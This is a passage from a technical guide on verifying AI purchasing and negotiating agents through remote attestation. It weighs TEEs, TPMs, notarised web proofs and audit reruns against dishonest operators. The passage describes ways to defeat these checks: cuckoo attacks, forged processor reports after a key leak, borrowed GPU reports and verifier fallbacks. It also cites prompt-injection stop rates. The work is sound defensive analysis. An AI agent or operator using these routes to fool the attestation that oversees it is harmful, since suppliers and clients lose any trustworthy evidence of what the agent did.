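0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1%

A verifier that accepts either root gets the 6.9% figure, because the forger can choose which one to attack. Verifiers often end up accepting either root through a fallback rule, such as accepting a TPM quote whenever the TEE report is unavailable, and an operator can make that report unavailable by unplugging a cable. If the supplier requires both roots, it turns away some honest orders when one service is down, so it needs a procedure for delaying an order or having a person review it.

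Two valid reports also have to describe the same machine. *CCxTrust* (2024), a design that combines a TEE with a TPM, warns that an attacker can present separate reports from the two as if they belonged together. *Proof of Cloud* describes a form of the cuckoo attack in which the attacker runs the confidential virtual machine on its own computer but forwards the TPM requests to an honest server in a cloud company's data centre.

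The design in *Proof of Cloud* compares the start-up measurements in the two reports when the cloud company manages the virtual machine. A customer who rents a whole server also controls the hypervisor, so the design adds another link in that case. The server's physical TPM releases a signing key only after the approved host software has started, and the processor's report includes a hash of that key. The prototype uses Intel TDX because AMD's SEV-SNP lacks comparable registers for measurements after launch.

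The paper's security proof assumes that nobody can forge a processor report, so it doesn't cover what happens after an Intel key leaks, which is when the supplier would most need the TPM. An operator with a stolen key could rent an honest server, start the approved software on it and forge a processor report with matching measurements. To prevent this, the processor report and the TPM quote should also both contain the hash of the same order-signing key. The approved software on the rented server would have the TPM sign only the key it had generated, so the operator could not get a quote for a key of its own.

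### Shared dependencies

The 0.1% figure depends on the two roots having nothing important in common. Suppose they share a component that fails in 1.5% of years and takes both of them down, and that this 1.5% is already part of the 5% and the 2%. The chance that both fail is then

0.015 + 0.985 × 0.0355 × 0.0051 ≈ 0.0152

or about 1.5%, fifteen times the figure for independent roots. The numbers 0.0355 and 0.0051 are each root's chance of failing for some other reason. In this example, nearly all the risk comes from the shared component.

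In a server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, the GPU's confidential mode depends on the processor's TEE, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) and Intel both point out. The two roots are therefore not fully independent, even though each company signs its own report.

An attacker who can forge the processor's report can therefore attach a genuine report from someone else's GPU, as TEE.fail demonstrated. If the processor's root has the 5% chance of failing, the combined evidence fails at least 5% of the time. An attacker who defeats only the GPU can also tamper with the model's computation there, which brings the total to 6.9%. Multiplying the two chances would give 0.1%, which understates the risk by a factor of 69.

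Spina and colleagues require the GPU's nonce to be computed from the same inputs as the processor's. This stops an operator from reusing an old GPU report, but an operator with a forged processor report can still send the correct nonce to a borrowed GPU.

Roots can also share something outside the machine. Two processors from different makers may sit in the same office, behind the same lock. Two kinds of evidence may also go through the same verifier, and Sadri Sinaki and colleagues note that a flaw in a shared library such as OpenSSL could compromise both verdicts. Before multiplying two probabilities, a designer should list the manufacturers, buildings, administrators, libraries and sources of reference values behind each root and check for any that the roots share.

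### An agent that calls a closed model

Suppose the purchasing agent's operator runs the harness on its own server and sends prompts to a company that doesn't publish its model's weights. The client wants evidence that this company's model chose the supplier, working from the client's purchasing rules and three real offers. The client suspects the operator, and has some reason to, since Grigor and colleagues cite developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

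Step 1 rules out the operator's keys, its TPM and any TEE in its office. Step 2 rules out the client's bank as a witness to this claim, because it sees payments but not model calls. Step 3 rules out mathematical proofs and reruns, because nobody outside the model company has the weights. That leaves web proofs, a TEE proxy in someone else's data centre and the model company's own records, if it will release them.

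The proxy is faster, but unlike a notary it would read the API key and the purchasing rules. If an attacker compromises the notary, the client can switch to another, but a leaked processor key could undermine every proxy on the same platform.

The client should therefore ask for web proofs of the model call and of the offers, from a notary that neither the operator nor the model company runs. The client should also supply the API key for the agent's account. Because the client already knows the key, the operator can reveal the part of the transcript that contains it. The client can then compare the account's usage record with the number of decisions. An operator that asked the same question 20 times and kept its favourite answer would leave 20 calls on the record. The client's bank can enforce the monthly limit.

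The client still has to accept the risk that the model company might serve a smaller model under the advertised name. The operator also sees each decision before anyone else. Grigor and colleagues exclude this advantage from their guarantees. In the purchasing case, the operator could buy the goods itself before sending the agent's order, then offer them to the client at a higher price.

### An open-weight model on rented GPUs

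Now suppose the operator runs a model with public weights on a GPU server rented from a cloud company. The client wants evidence that this model produced each order and that the spending check ran. The adversaries are the operator, the cloud company's administrators and the agent itself.

Step 1 removes keys that the operator holds and any virtual TPM that runs in the cloud host's software. Step 2 removes web proofs, because the operator runs the model server, so a notarised reply would show only what that server returned. A TEE can support both parts of the claim, while proofs and reruns can support the part about the model.

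Step 3 leaves all three roots available, provided the operator can find a server with confidential mode on both the processor and the GPU. The TEE reduces throughput by 1% to 39%, a 1% audit adds about one rerun per hundred outputs, and a proof takes at least 40 times the computing of an ordinary run. A rerun discloses the prompts to an auditor. A proof needs an integer version of the model, which may answer differently from the one the client chose.

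The client should require the TEE and also appoint an auditor to rerun every order above 10,000 euros and a random 1% of the other outputs. The rerun doesn't depend on Intel's or NVIDIA's keys, so it is close to an independent second root for the claim about the model. Suppose the TEE has a 5% chance of failing in a year, and an operator that exploits the failure falsifies 100 small orders. A 1% audit with a perfect test would miss all of them 37% of the time, so the chance of undetected fraud that year is about 1.8%. The client, not the operator, has to provide the sampling seed.

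For the TEE, the client needs evidence that the server is in the cloud company's data centre. *Proof of Cloud* assumes that the company guards its hardware and issues honest certificates, but treats the host's software as hostile. It argues that a physical attack on its own customers would probably cost the company more in lost business than it could gain. If the model uses several GPUs, the client should follow Spina and colleagues' rule that each GPU must supply its own report and that the whole machine fails attestation if any GPU does.

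Most of the remaining risk is in the spending check, because the auditor reruns the model but not the harness. A bug in the measured harness, or a physical attack with help from inside the data centre, could let a forbidden order through. The client's bank can limit the loss by refusing payments above the monthly total.

### Two rivals on their own premises

Two competing haulage firms want their agents to trade spare space on each other's lorries. Each agent knows the lowest price its owner would accept, and each firm runs its agent on its own servers. Both agents would have to reveal their prices to some program to get a quick match. Each firm wants evidence that the other will use its price only for matching.

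The adversary is the rival, who has administrator rights and a key to the server room. Step 1 therefore rules out software keys, TPMs and TEEs at both sites. Buying processors from two makers would not help, since the same person could attack both in the same room.

Step 2 rules out most of the remaining options. A mathematical proof could show that a program computed the match correctly, but not that the rival kept no copy of the price. A rerun has the same weakness and would also require each firm to reveal its model and prompts to the auditor. The firms need a place where neither can read the data.

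They should move only the matching step to a confidential virtual machine at a cloud company that neither firm controls. The program can be short, perhaps a few hundred lines that compare two prices and return a deal or a refusal. Engineers from both firms should read it, build it from source and compute the expected measurement themselves. Each agent checks the machine's report and location before sending a price. The rest of each agent stays on its owner's premises without attestation, and both firms sign any deal.

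The cloud company, or a government that compels it, might still be able to learn both prices. Either firm can also submit a false minimum price, and no root can detect this because the program cannot check what the owner would really accept. If repeated offers would let a rival work out the price, the program should limit the number of offers per lorry.

If the firms cannot agree on a neutral host, each should send only information it can safely let the other keep. They can still hold each other to a deal by signing offers and acceptances with ordinary keys, but neither should claim to have attested its agent to the other.

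### Who runs the verifier

The relying party should run the verifier or choose who does. According to Sokolov, a self-report puts the verifier and the relying party into the same software stack as the evidence, and the RATS architecture separates them. An operator that sends the supplier a signed "pass" from its own verifier removes that separation. A small supplier without the staff to run a verifier can pay a specialist to run one, or share one with other suppliers, as long as the operator can't replace it.

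Whoever holds the reference values has almost as much influence. Bicakci points out that the strength of the evidence depends partly on how current the list of approved measurements is. If the list still contains last year's harness, that version will be approved along with its bugs. Each entry should therefore have an expiry date and the name of the person or company that inspected the program.

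In all three cases, the relying party can get reference values without taking them from the party it suspects. The client can hash its own purchasing rules. Anyone can hash the published files of an open-weight model. The haulage firms can each build the matching program and compare results.

Several parties may need to supply values for one machine. Spina and colleagues require the verifier to distinguish the platform vendor's values from the customer's, for instance by using separate signing keys, so that a dishonest customer administrator cannot approve an altered kernel. If the GPU's evidence passes through the GPU maker's online service, the supplier depends on that service as well as on the hardware.

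Agents from many organisations need a way to divide these jobs without a common authority. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, from November 2026, describes a design in which each organisation runs its own certificate authority. Two organisations that want to work together exchange only their authorities' public keys. Each authority may vouch only for its own organisation's agents, so an attacker who takes over one authority cannot create agents in another organisation's name.

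The caller's authority also writes the approved model, tool list and prompt hash into the agent's identity token. Each request carries a signed report of what the agent is running now, and a proxy at the receiving organisation compares the report with the token.

| Job | Who does it in ATI | Who should do it for the 40,000-euro order |
|---|---|---|
| Issue the agent's identity | The caller's organisation | The operator, for its own agents only |
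| Set the reference values | The caller's organisation | The client or an auditor that the supplier accepts |
| Take the measurements | The caller's own host | A TEE in a data centre the operator does not control |
| Check the evidence | The receiving organisation | The supplier or a verifier it chooses |
| Revoke an identity | Each receiving organisation, on its own list | The supplier, which also checks the manufacturer's list |

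ATI works well for an honest organisation that fears someone will tamper with its agents. It gives the supplier little protection against a dishonest operator, because the operator would supply both the reference values and the measurements. The paper acknowledges that a compromised host can falsify its reports and that the designers have not built a hardware root.

Its experiments tested 14 kinds of attack in a simulation, with five models, five wordings and three repetitions for most settings. The share of attacks stopped rose from 43% without ATI to 84% with its checks on identity, certificates, configuration and tool calls. For the 11 kinds of attack that the researchers ran under every setting, the share rose from 40% to 80%. ATI stopped every attempt to use a swapped model, but only 52% of prompt injections, compared with 51% without it.

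Those results are weaker evidence for ATI's cross-organisation check than they may seem. The simulation checked the configuration of the agent that received a request, and the check ran in the same process as that agent. The check on the caller's configuration is in a separate software package that the experiments did not use. The researchers also have not measured how long recovery takes after someone steals a key.

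### Signs of a bad choice

Someone who has to judge an existing design can often find its weaknesses without reading any code.

- The operator is its own verifier. The supplier should ask for the raw evidence and check it elsewhere.
- Nobody outside the operator can obtain the reference values or find out who inspected the programs behind them.
- There is no revocation plan. A usable plan names the person who decides that a key has leaked, sets a time limit for telling every verifier, and explains how to assess old records. The supplier can test it by asking the operator to revoke a trial key.
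- The list of adversaries leaves out the operator. Grigor and colleagues looked at seven platforms for "autonomous" agents and found that the operator controlled execution on four of them. None of the seven made its agents fully independent of the operator.
- Several agents share one credential. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys. An investigator cannot tell which of those agents acted, and revoking the key stops them all.
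- The sales material names a chip but no claim. "Our agents run in a TEE" doesn't tell the supplier whether the measurements cover the prompt, the GPU or the spending check.
- The verifier accepts weaker evidence when the stronger kind is missing.
- A failed check has no consequences. The supplier can find out by submitting a test order with an altered quote and seeing whether its own system ships the goods.
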